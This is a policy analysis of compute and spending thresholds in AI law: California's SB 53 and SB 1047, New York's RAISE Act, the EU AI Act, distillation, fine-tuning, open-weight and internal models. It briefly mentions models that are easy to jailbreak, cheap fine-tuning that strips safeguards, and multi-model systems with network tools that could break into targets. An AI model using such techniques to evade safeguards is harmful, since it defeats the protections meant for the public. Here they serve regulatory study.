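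Compute spent when a model is used does not count towards a training threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds no obligations tied to this compute in the EU's threshold, the revoked American order or Britain's emerging approach. Oddly, the EU counts a privately generated token if the developer trains a model on it, but not if the model writes it for a customer. Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons at length. The hundredfold reduction is an illustration, and the true figure surely varies by task.

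There is better evidence that the effect is large enough to mislead testers. Most tests limit how much compute an AI agent may use. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports that raising the limit changed which tasks agents could solve and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. The institute had already found in March 2026 that tests with modest limits understated what models could do in hacking tasks.

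Arnold and Bernardo defend training compute on the grounds that a model trained with more compute usually does better for a given amount of reasoning. This is compatible with the points above, and it is a good reason to expect training compute to rank models that use similar methods. But a legal threshold has to mark a level of concern, which is harder than ranking models, and that level can move when users become willing to pay for more reasoning.

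### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much compute the leading closed models used. Kaplan then disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. He also said that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

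According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on social media that the figure includes training after pretraining. That makes it roughly comparable with California's total, although California has no clear rule on synthetic data.

A reply to the post shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that an Opus 4 model, from one of Anthropic's larger lines, used 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. That makes 78 trillion tokens, and the usual formula gives

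6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After the disclosure he revised the guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The two guesses fall on opposite sides of the American threshold, and neither is absurd. A state official without access to the company's records would also have trouble telling which side the model is on.

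Anthropic's strongest models may be among the exceptions. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable probably used more than 10^26 operations and that several Opus models used less. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's jump in ability, also lists greater training compute as a likely factor. If they are right, the threshold still covers the models that have worried governments most.

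SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations may soon stop covering models as capable as Fable 5. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since its pretraining are about three times as efficient. A developer using those methods could then match Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations. SB 53 applies only *above* that number, so a modest further improvement would leave an equivalent model outside the law. These are one commentator's guesses, but the rate of progress they imply is not unusual.

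Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability, yet calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are consistent because laboratories use chips for many things besides the final training run, including testing the ideas that make that run efficient. The Commission's guidelines exclude exploratory research and failed experiments from the compute count, so a company can spend heavily on research and still have a modest compute total for the model it sells.

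The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN called it really bad news for them, since a smaller training run is easier to hide. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which nobody has determined.

### What it means under California's law

Under SB 53, a single training run above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year makes it a large frontier developer, according to National Law Review. The company remains a frontier developer even if it later trains only smaller models.

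Anthropic is almost certainly a large frontier developer, though this is an inference from its revenue, which is far above the limit, and from Kaplan's wording, which suggests that at least one Claude model used more than 10^26 operations. Some duties apply to a large frontier developer however small its latest model is. Anthropic must have a published safety framework and must not silence employees who report catastrophic dangers.

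Other duties concern particular models. The framework has to cover the developer's *frontier models*, those above the threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes a transparency report for each model released, which the act requires only for frontier models. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, large developers' summaries of the risks of internal use also concern frontier models. Developers have to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models, but the act only encourages them to report incidents involving their smaller models.

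If Kaplan's totals match the way California counts compute, SB 53 didn't require a transparency report for most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier. That conclusion is also an inference, and it concerns only what the law required. Anthropic routinely publishes long safety reports on its models.

The gap would be wider for a company that had never trained anything above the threshold. If a start-up used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as the best Claude models below 10^26, it wouldn't be a frontier developer, so it would owe no incident reports and its staff would have none of the act's whistleblower protection. The EU would presume that the same model posed systemic risk, because its training used more than 10^25 operations.

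Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a related gap soon after California passed the law. DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. This extra risk came from weak safeguards, which no measure of compute or ability would have detected.

In November 2026, California Governor Newsom's office announced expert-backed recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), including baseline standards set by the state for all AI companies and independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopted them, it would matter less whether a model is above or below the 10^26 threshold.

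### More models above the threshold

The opposite problem is that a law written for a few companies comes to cover many as training runs grow and more of them cross the compute line. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this scope creep.

Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The projected number nearly doubles each year. Epoch bases its projection on trends in the estimated compute behind existing models. It counts a model as notable if it meets criteria such as advancing the state of the art or having many users.

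*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) makes a separate forecast by projecting the total compute developers will use for training and dividing it among large and small models in roughly the proportions seen in the past. It forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's two figures imply about 56 models above 10^26 by 2028, near the bottom of the paper's range for that threshold.

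Both forecasts depend on outside estimates of compute, so Kaplan's correction affects them. If outsiders had overstated every developer's compute threefold, and the size of large training runs grows fourfold a year, models would cross the threshold roughly nine and a half months later than forecast. If the number of models still nearly doubled each year, about 120 would be above 10^26 in 2030 instead of 200.

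That is a substantial cut, but the total would still be many times the handful of models above the threshold in 2025. The calculation also applies Kaplan's correction for one company to the whole industry. The forecasts would be further off if developers were turning to better methods *instead of* larger runs, because run sizes would then grow more slowly. One year of Claude models is too little evidence to tell whether that is happening, and Nesov expects Anthropic's next big model to use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

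It is less clear that 200 covered models would be too many. The Center for Data Innovation objects that the threshold was meant to capture a handful of systems, but the efficiency gains that allow strong models to be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations also make models above that threshold stronger. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a training run of 10^26 operations in 2030 would be equivalent to one of about 1.3 × 10^29 operations with 2026 methods. If gains continued near that pace, a competent developer crossing the threshold in 2030 would produce a model well beyond today's best.

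Whether such a model belongs under the rule depends on the rule's purpose. If lawmakers wanted to watch only the few leading companies, 200 models would be far too many. But SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines by deaths and damage, so a model that can help kill 50 people belongs under the law even if 199 others can do the same. The law would cover too many models only if society's defences had made those abilities much less dangerous, or if many of the models had been trained so badly that they lacked them.

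The burden would also grow more slowly than the number of models. A company that released a dozen models would write one framework for all of them, though each model would need its own transparency report.

### Hooker's criticism and the reply

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, set out many of these objections in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued mainly that the relationship between training compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. As one example, she said that Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model from 2023, was far outperformed a year later by smaller models such as Meta's Llama 3 8B. Falcon had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, while the Llama model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual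 formula, training the Llama model took about a fifth as much compute.

Hooker also argued that developers can make a model more capable after training, such as by letting it search for information or try a problem several ways. She preferred thresholds that adjust to the range of existing models, combined with other measures of risk. No model on the market had used 10^26 operations at the time, so her warning about that number was partly a prediction. Kaplan's disclosure supports it more directly than Falcon did, because it concerns leading models and a threshold now in force.

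The usual reply, which Heim and Koessler made in the same year, is that compute only has to be a first filter. Even critics often accept this. Ansari finds broad agreement in the research literature that a compute threshold is useful for choosing which models to examine but inadequate as a complete system of regulation.

The reply that compute is only a first screen answers the complaint that it is a poor measure of risk, because a screen can be crude if a better test follows. When the screen catches a harmless model, as it would have caught a second Falcon trained with 30 times the compute, officials can look more closely and exempt it. The EU has a procedure for this, but California, New York and Illinois don't, so the reply doesn't apply to their laws.

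It does much less to answer the complaint about models that never reach the threshold, because those models never get a closer look. One argument does address that complaint. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) observes that better methods let small developers reach old levels of ability with less compute, but also let the developers with the most compute reach new ones. If those largest developers discover each dangerous ability first, a threshold set at their level will catch it when it first appears, and governments will have some time to prepare before models trained with less compute catch up.

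This defence was reasonable when the most capable models were also the ones trained with the most compute. It is weaker now that some Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations have advanced the frontier. It would be somewhat stronger if the most dangerous abilities, such as Mythos's hacking skills, still appeared first in larger training runs, as Nesov's guesses suggest.

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would catch more of the missing models, but it would also roughly double the number of models covered in Kumar and Manning's forecast. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, this tenfold cut would offset only 15 months of gains.

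Even a very low training threshold cannot measure what users do with a model afterwards. Ansari would add controls at the point of use, such as monitoring by the companies that run models for customers. Of the 20 mechanisms Ansari reviews, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state running its own copy of a model.

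## Adding the developer's size and spending

Several laws and bills add a financial condition to the compute threshold, based on the cost of the training run, the developer's revenue or its yearly spending on AI. If a model has to meet both conditions, the financial one can only narrow coverage. It can exempt some harmless models, but it can't add a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions the alternative of covering any model that meets at least one of several thresholds, such as one for general capability and others for particular dangers.

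A compute threshold alone exempts small developers, who can't afford training runs large enough to reach it. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, counts this as an advantage for competition. But as computing gets cheaper, smaller developers can afford to cross the threshold, which is why California's legislators first added a dollar figure.

### SB 1047 and its $100 million condition

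The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by Senator Scott Wiener, covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer had to price the computing at average cloud rates on the day training began, so a company with its own chips and cheap electricity couldn't avoid coverage by reporting its lower actual costs.

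The dollar figure was a late amendment. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, it answered critics who expected the compute threshold to cover far more than frontier models as prices fell. The chip in the earlier illustration, which averages 4 × 10^14 operations per second, needs about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. The effect of the amendment depends on the hourly rent:

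| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations needed to meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |

At $2 an hour, the cost condition doesn't change which models are covered. Below about $1.44, it sets the threshold, and the amount of computing a model must use to be covered rises as computing gets cheaper. This limits the number of covered models but also leaves stronger models uncovered. If the price of computing halved over two years while training methods became six times as efficient each year, a $100 million run would achieve what would have cost $7.2 billion two years earlier.

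The bill required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. They couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and from 2026 they had to hire an independent auditor every year.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

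These complaints support opposite changes, since the one about small models is a reason to cover more of them and the one about basic functions is a reason to require less of large ones. Deleting the $100 million condition wouldn't have covered small models, because they fall below 10^26 operations anyway. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi attacked the alternative of regulating uses, arguing that nobody could enforce such limits on users, or on a system that someone had already built unsafely.

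Newsom was right that a model's cost does not always match its danger. The best evidence so far is Anthropic's disclosure that some of its leading models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Those are general-purpose models from a very large developer, so they show a weakness in the compute threshold but not that small companies are the main source of danger.

### California's $500 million revenue line

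Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also doesn't cover small, specialised models. It imposes much lighter duties than SB 1047 and has no training-cost condition. Instead, the extent of a frontier developer's duties depends on its revenue.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act doesn't limit this total to revenue from AI or from California. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is under its control or has the same controlling owner. A conglomerate therefore can't avoid the threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. The total excludes the revenue of investors that hold a minority stake without control.

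The threshold was $100 million until shortly before the final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the increase among several concessions to the bill's opponents, along with the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

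| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly; explain material changes within 30 days |
| Report on each new frontier model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
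| Risks from internal use | No duty | Regular summaries to the state, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state | Same |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Also nothing false about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation; notice of their rights | Also an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates |
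| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row weakens several of the others. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident, but if it doesn't, the attorney general can't seek a civil penalty under SB 53. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue.

Revenue is easy to check, and last year's figure is settled before this year's training starts. But that figure is out of date for a fast-growing company. A start-up that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

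### New York's change of measure

New York first chose to measure spending. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, counting only the final training run at American cloud prices. It imposed duties on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. Anyone who had trained a model above both thresholds had already spent that much. The total spending requirement therefore made a difference only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled from other models, since the act covered distilled models starting at $5 million each.

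Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments removed the cost condition and adopted California's two tiers, with the same $500 million revenue threshold.

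Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the result as a narrower group of large developers, with maximum penalties a tenth of what they had been. An investor-funded laboratory with $50 million in revenue and a $150 million training run, for example, had the full duties under the old text but has only the light ones under the new. The new text could also cover some companies that the old one would have left out, such as a conglomerate that trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations for $80 million, once prices allow it.

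The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also requires large developers to file a statement with the state listing their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and share the cost of the office that administers the law. As in California, the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would go further and cover developers based on facts about the company, even if none of its models exceeds a threshold. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, appeared in July 2025, after Ball had joined the White House science office. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier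 systems.

Because plans count, this trigger would cover a well-funded laboratory before it sold anything. Anthropic's low compute totals wouldn't affect whether a company that spends billions is covered, because its coverage wouldn't depend on the size of any training run.

Their main reason is that some of the danger comes from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch such failures. If it uses a model only in-house, for instance to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the staff and other software involved.

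Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a company with two models. The stronger one can carry out long tasks by itself but lacks secret data about biological threats, which the weaker, low-skilled model has. Each may look acceptable when tested separately, but together they could be dangerous. A law that covers only the stronger model might never lead anyone to examine the pair.

They compare AI with finance, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast AI with medicines. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve each drug separately. The comparison with finance suits AI that a company runs on its own servers and keeps changing better than it suits open-weight models, which the developer can't control once people have downloaded them.

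Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They also think it would be harder to evade. The rules for counting compute are open to interpretation, so a developer could choose a reading that keeps a model just below the threshold. To evade a spending threshold, a developer could try to split its research budget among several companies, but the attempt would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier, and courts already have ways to treat related companies as one.

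The comparison makes spending look a little easier to measure than it is. Someone would have to decide how much of a technology company's data centre and payroll costs went to general-purpose AI rather than advertising or search, which could be as contentious as counting discarded synthetic data. As with compute, the dispute would matter only to companies near the threshold.

The paper also describes a compromise in which training one model above a threshold brings the whole company under the rules. SB 53 became law less than three months later with much of this design, including duties on security, internal governance and whistleblowers. In 2026 Lawfare reported that the executive branch was considering another idea from finance, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Officials would still need to define "frontier developer" to know who had to join.

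### Three kinds of company

Three invented companies illustrate how the measures differ, assuming computing costs $2 per chip-hour. A retailer with $40 billion in revenue spends $300 million on AI and trains a mediocre model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A start-up with $20 million in revenue spends $250 million of its investors' money on a model that is extremely good at hacking. A foreign company earns $30 billion worldwide but almost nothing in the United States, spends $1.5 billion on AI and offers its model to Americans for free.

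| Company and training compute | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Full duties | Not covered |
| Start-up, 1.1 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Light duties | Not covered |
| Start-up, 4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign company, 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Full duties | Covered |

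The retailer has to write a full safety framework for an unremarkable model because its grocery revenue is high. The best argument for using revenue is that a company this large can easily afford the paperwork. But revenue doesn't show whether the company is a serious AI developer. Spending on AI is better evidence, and the $1 billion spending trigger excludes the retailer.

The start-up is a harder test, and the two newer approaches do worse on it than the older bills. If it uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations, SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act cover it in full because it spent about $153 million on the training run. Under SB 53, it must provide a short factual report and notice of any critical safety incident, but it faces no civil penalty if it provides neither. If better methods let it build the same model with 4 × 10^25 operations, none of the four rules applies. This resembles the case Newsom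 raised in his veto message.

Counting worldwide revenue gives a sensible result for the foreign company. A test based on local sales would have exempted the company because it gives its model away, even though Americans could use the model as freely as any other. But a state would struggle to check the accounts and computing records of a private company abroad, or to collect a penalty from one with no local assets. New York's act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The spending trigger also works less well for foreign companies, because the same research costs less in a country with lower salaries. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act avoided that problem by pricing compute at market rates.

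### The case for staying with models

In the comments by Weil and colleagues, Arnold and Bernardo argue that the special problems of advanced general-purpose models come from the models themselves, "not their creators", who vary widely. The hacking start-up fits their argument, because its lack of money doesn't make its model any safer. They would deal with company size separately, by exempting small businesses where that is safe or giving them fewer duties, such as having to report but not to run tests. They also suggest lifting some duties for a model if months of use show that it hasn't added to a particular risk. That would help the retailer, which has no such option under SB 53.

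Ball and Ramakrishnan take the small-company problem more seriously than the risk of evasion. They accept that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, rules for the biggest spenders might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the other developers. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules because new kinds of danger are likely to appear at those companies first.

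A law could close part of the gap without choosing between the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention triggers that a company can meet in more than one way. If California applied its full duties to any frontier developer with either $500 million in revenue or a $100 million training run, the start-up would have to publish a safety framework for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but would still have no duties for one trained with 4 × 10^25.

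## What counts as one model: modified, distilled, open-weight and unreleased models

Most laws apply their thresholds to "a model", but developers usually produce several versions of each one. They keep training a model after release, make smaller versions and sell it with different safeguards. Other people who obtain the weights make their own versions. Counting every version as a new model adds paperwork, but regulators can miss a change that makes one version dangerous if they all count as the same model.

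The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pretraining run, and it treats everything the developer later does to the model, before or after release, as part of the same model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would therefore count as one model in the EU if they came from the same pretraining run. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing and reducing the risks throughout the model's life.

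California uses a smaller unit, the model version. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The act doesn't define that phrase, and large developers set their own criteria in their safety frameworks. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would have the Commerce Department write the criteria instead. Its definition covers changes in how a developer offers a model, such as publishing the weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding a feature, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. These changes need no further training, so they wouldn't add to a count of training compute.

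### Fine-tuning by another company

In the EU, a model's "provider" is responsible for it. When one company modifies another's model, the Commission treats the modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

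Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. An engineering company obtains the weights and trains them on another 14.6 trillion tokens, using 3.5 × 10^25 operations. That is less than a third of the original total (4 × 10^25), so the company doesn't become the provider. It would if it used 17 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Training the same model on a billion extra tokens takes 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the original total.

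The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would treat people who modify large models more strictly than people who make the same change to small ones.

If the engineering company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The engineering company used ten times that much, so it would be the provider. A developer that keeps its compute figures secret can therefore make other companies responsible for modified versions when they otherwise would not be.

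A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models. If the original was not a systemic-risk model, the new provider needs to document only its own changes and the data it added.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, would have set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The engineering company's run meets both conditions and would cost about $49 million at $2 per chip-hour on the chips assumed earlier. SB 1047 would therefore have made the company responsible for its version, but the EU criterion does not. The two thresholds are further apart for larger models. If the original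 took 10^27 operations, SB 1047's threshold would be 3% of the original compute, while the EU's would still be a third.

SB 1047 treated a copy fine-tuned below its threshold as a "covered model derivative", and required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Read literally, though, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On that reading, fine-tuning that removed the safeguards for $50,000 would have produced neither a covered model nor a derivative. The original developer would still have had to prepare for such changes, because its safety protocol had to explain how it tested for the risks of post-training modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards.

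Changes like this, which take little compute, are the main weakness of any compute-based threshold for fine-tuning. The European Commission has some room to respond, since the one-third figure is indicative under its guidelines and the underlying test includes changes in systemic risk. However, its *General FAQ* presents the figure more firmly, as the specific condition for becoming a provider.

California and New York now have no separate threshold for fine-tuning. Their definition of a frontier developer also seems to exclude a company that adds a little training to someone else's model. If the company removes the model's safeguards and an incident follows, it probably doesn't have to report the incident. The original developer has to report incidents involving its own frontier models, but could argue that the altered model is no longer one of them.

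### Distilled models

Distillation lets a developer skip much of the compute-intensive part of training. The smaller model, called the student, is trained to copy the larger model's answers without repeating the trial and error that produced them, so its own training compute excludes most of the computation used to develop its abilities.

Suppose the model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations writes 2 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a student with 30 billion active parameters:

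Training the student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Writing the text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The EU counts both figures if the text is private, for a total of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a fifth of the EU's threshold and a sixtieth of the compute used to train the larger model. A student this small would lose some of its teacher's ability, and how much depends on the task. But it could keep one dangerous skill, particularly if the developer chose the text to preserve that skill.

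The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to get a cheaper model from a strong one. They include quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them.

In the EU, whether a student model is covered may also depend on who makes it. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends, and it counts a developer's later work on its own model as part of that model. If a developer distils its own flagship, the student may therefore fall under the same duties. If a rival trained an identical student on answers bought from the flagship's public service, that student would be under the threshold, unless the Commission designated it individually.

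As first passed, New York's RAISE Act counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one above the act's main thresholds and the distilled model's final training run cost more than $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

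Training the student in the example would cost about $500,000, a tenth of the clause's minimum, so the clause would not have covered it. The clause also did not cover students of students, because the teacher itself had to be above 10^26 operations and $100 million. For the same reason, it would not cover a student of any Claude model that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Someone would also have had to decide whether two models' capabilities were similar, a kind of judgement that compute thresholds are supposed to avoid.

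A start-up with a single distilled model that cost $6 million also had no duties under the act, which applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million in total. In practice, the clause mainly covered smaller versions that the biggest developers made of their own models.

New York removed the clause in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, counts "material modifications" towards the total. A regulator could argue that these include distillation, but the argument is weak when the student is a separate model with its own weights.

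### Open-weight models

A government can do little by designating a model once its developer has published the weights. The developer can't cut off a dangerous user or force anyone to install a safer version, because people run their own copies. Early access gives hospitals and banks no head start if attackers already have the model. The European Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but that won't erase the copies on private machines. The shutdown required by SB 1047 likewise covered only copies under the developer's control. A late designation might still warn defenders about what they face.

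The decision on whether an open-weight model is covered has to come before release. The EU's notice can arrive before pretraining begins, which is early enough. The FRONTIER Act would help when a developer sells access to a model first and publishes the weights later, because publication could count as a substantial modification and require a new report. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. That timing would suit open-weight models, but the government's framework reportedly excludes them.

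The EU exempts open-source developers from some duties, but only for models below the systemic-risk level. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires companies with very many users to get separate permission, even though many people would call it open.

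These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. The developer of an open-source model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the same duties as the developer of a closed one, unless it persuades the Commission that its model isn't among the most advanced. It can test the model before release as well as any other developer, but it has few ways to meet the continuing duty to reduce risks afterwards, which is a reason to require more of it before release.

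A developer outside the EU can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU market from the model's distribution. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the provider, which would make it responsible for a model it didn't train and may know little about.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that such models can also lead to harm. Someone can steal the weights, or the model can damage systems that staff connect it to. Whether a law applies to an unreleased model depends on which event triggers the law's duties.

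| Rule | Before or during training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Security, shutdown capability and a safety protocol | Risk assessment and safeguards; no use if the risk is unreasonable | Same as for internal use |
| RAISE Act as first passed | None | Published protocol and safeguards; no use if the risk is unreasonable | Same as for internal use |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Company becomes a frontier developer when training starts | Large developers send the state regular risk summaries | Transparency report |
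| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission | Can count as placing the model on the market | Full duties |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developer may ask whether the model qualifies | None | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |

New York made the biggest change by redefining "deploy". In the first RAISE Act, deploying a model included using it, with exceptions for developing that model, evaluating frontier models and complying with the law. A company that used a finished model to design its successor would have deployed the finished model, and would have needed to publish a safety protocol first. Under the amended act, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. The same company can now start designing the successor without publishing anything about the model it uses, though a large developer's framework must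 cover the risks of internal use.

It is less clear how the EU would treat this company. The Commission considers a model on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The company could argue that designing a successor is research, and the Commission could reply that the company's whole business depends on that research.

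A release trigger makes sense if the main worry is what customers will do with a model, but it comes too late to prevent theft or sabotage inside the company. A training trigger is early enough for that, but it comes before test results are available. SB 1047 therefore tied its risk assessment to a second trigger, the model's first real use inside or outside the company.

### One model or a system of several

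All these rules apply to individual models. The AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) objects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that dangerous abilities increasingly come from systems of models that call one another, share memory and use tools. De Mooy also notes that developers can arrange their computing to stay under a compute threshold.

Testing models separately can miss what they can do together. Suppose a security firm connects three models. One plans, one writes code, and one reads the results and suggests corrections. The firm also gives them tools to scan networks and run programs. Tested alone, the planner can't execute anything, and the code-writer has no information about the target. Together, the three models may be able to break into it. Without the network tools, they would be much less dangerous, although their weights would be identical. The risk depends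 partly on permissions, which neither a compute count nor a test of one model would capture.

De Mooy thinks no current law reviews such systems adequately. Some laws reach them indirectly, through the model's developer. SB 1047 counted a covered model combined with other software as a derivative, and the first RAISE Act required developers to test whether combining a model with other software, or running it with more compute, would increase the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts harm from such a combination if the model materially contributed to the harm. But the security firm hasn't trained a model, so it isn't a frontier developer and has no duties under the state laws, even though it chose the tools and permissions.

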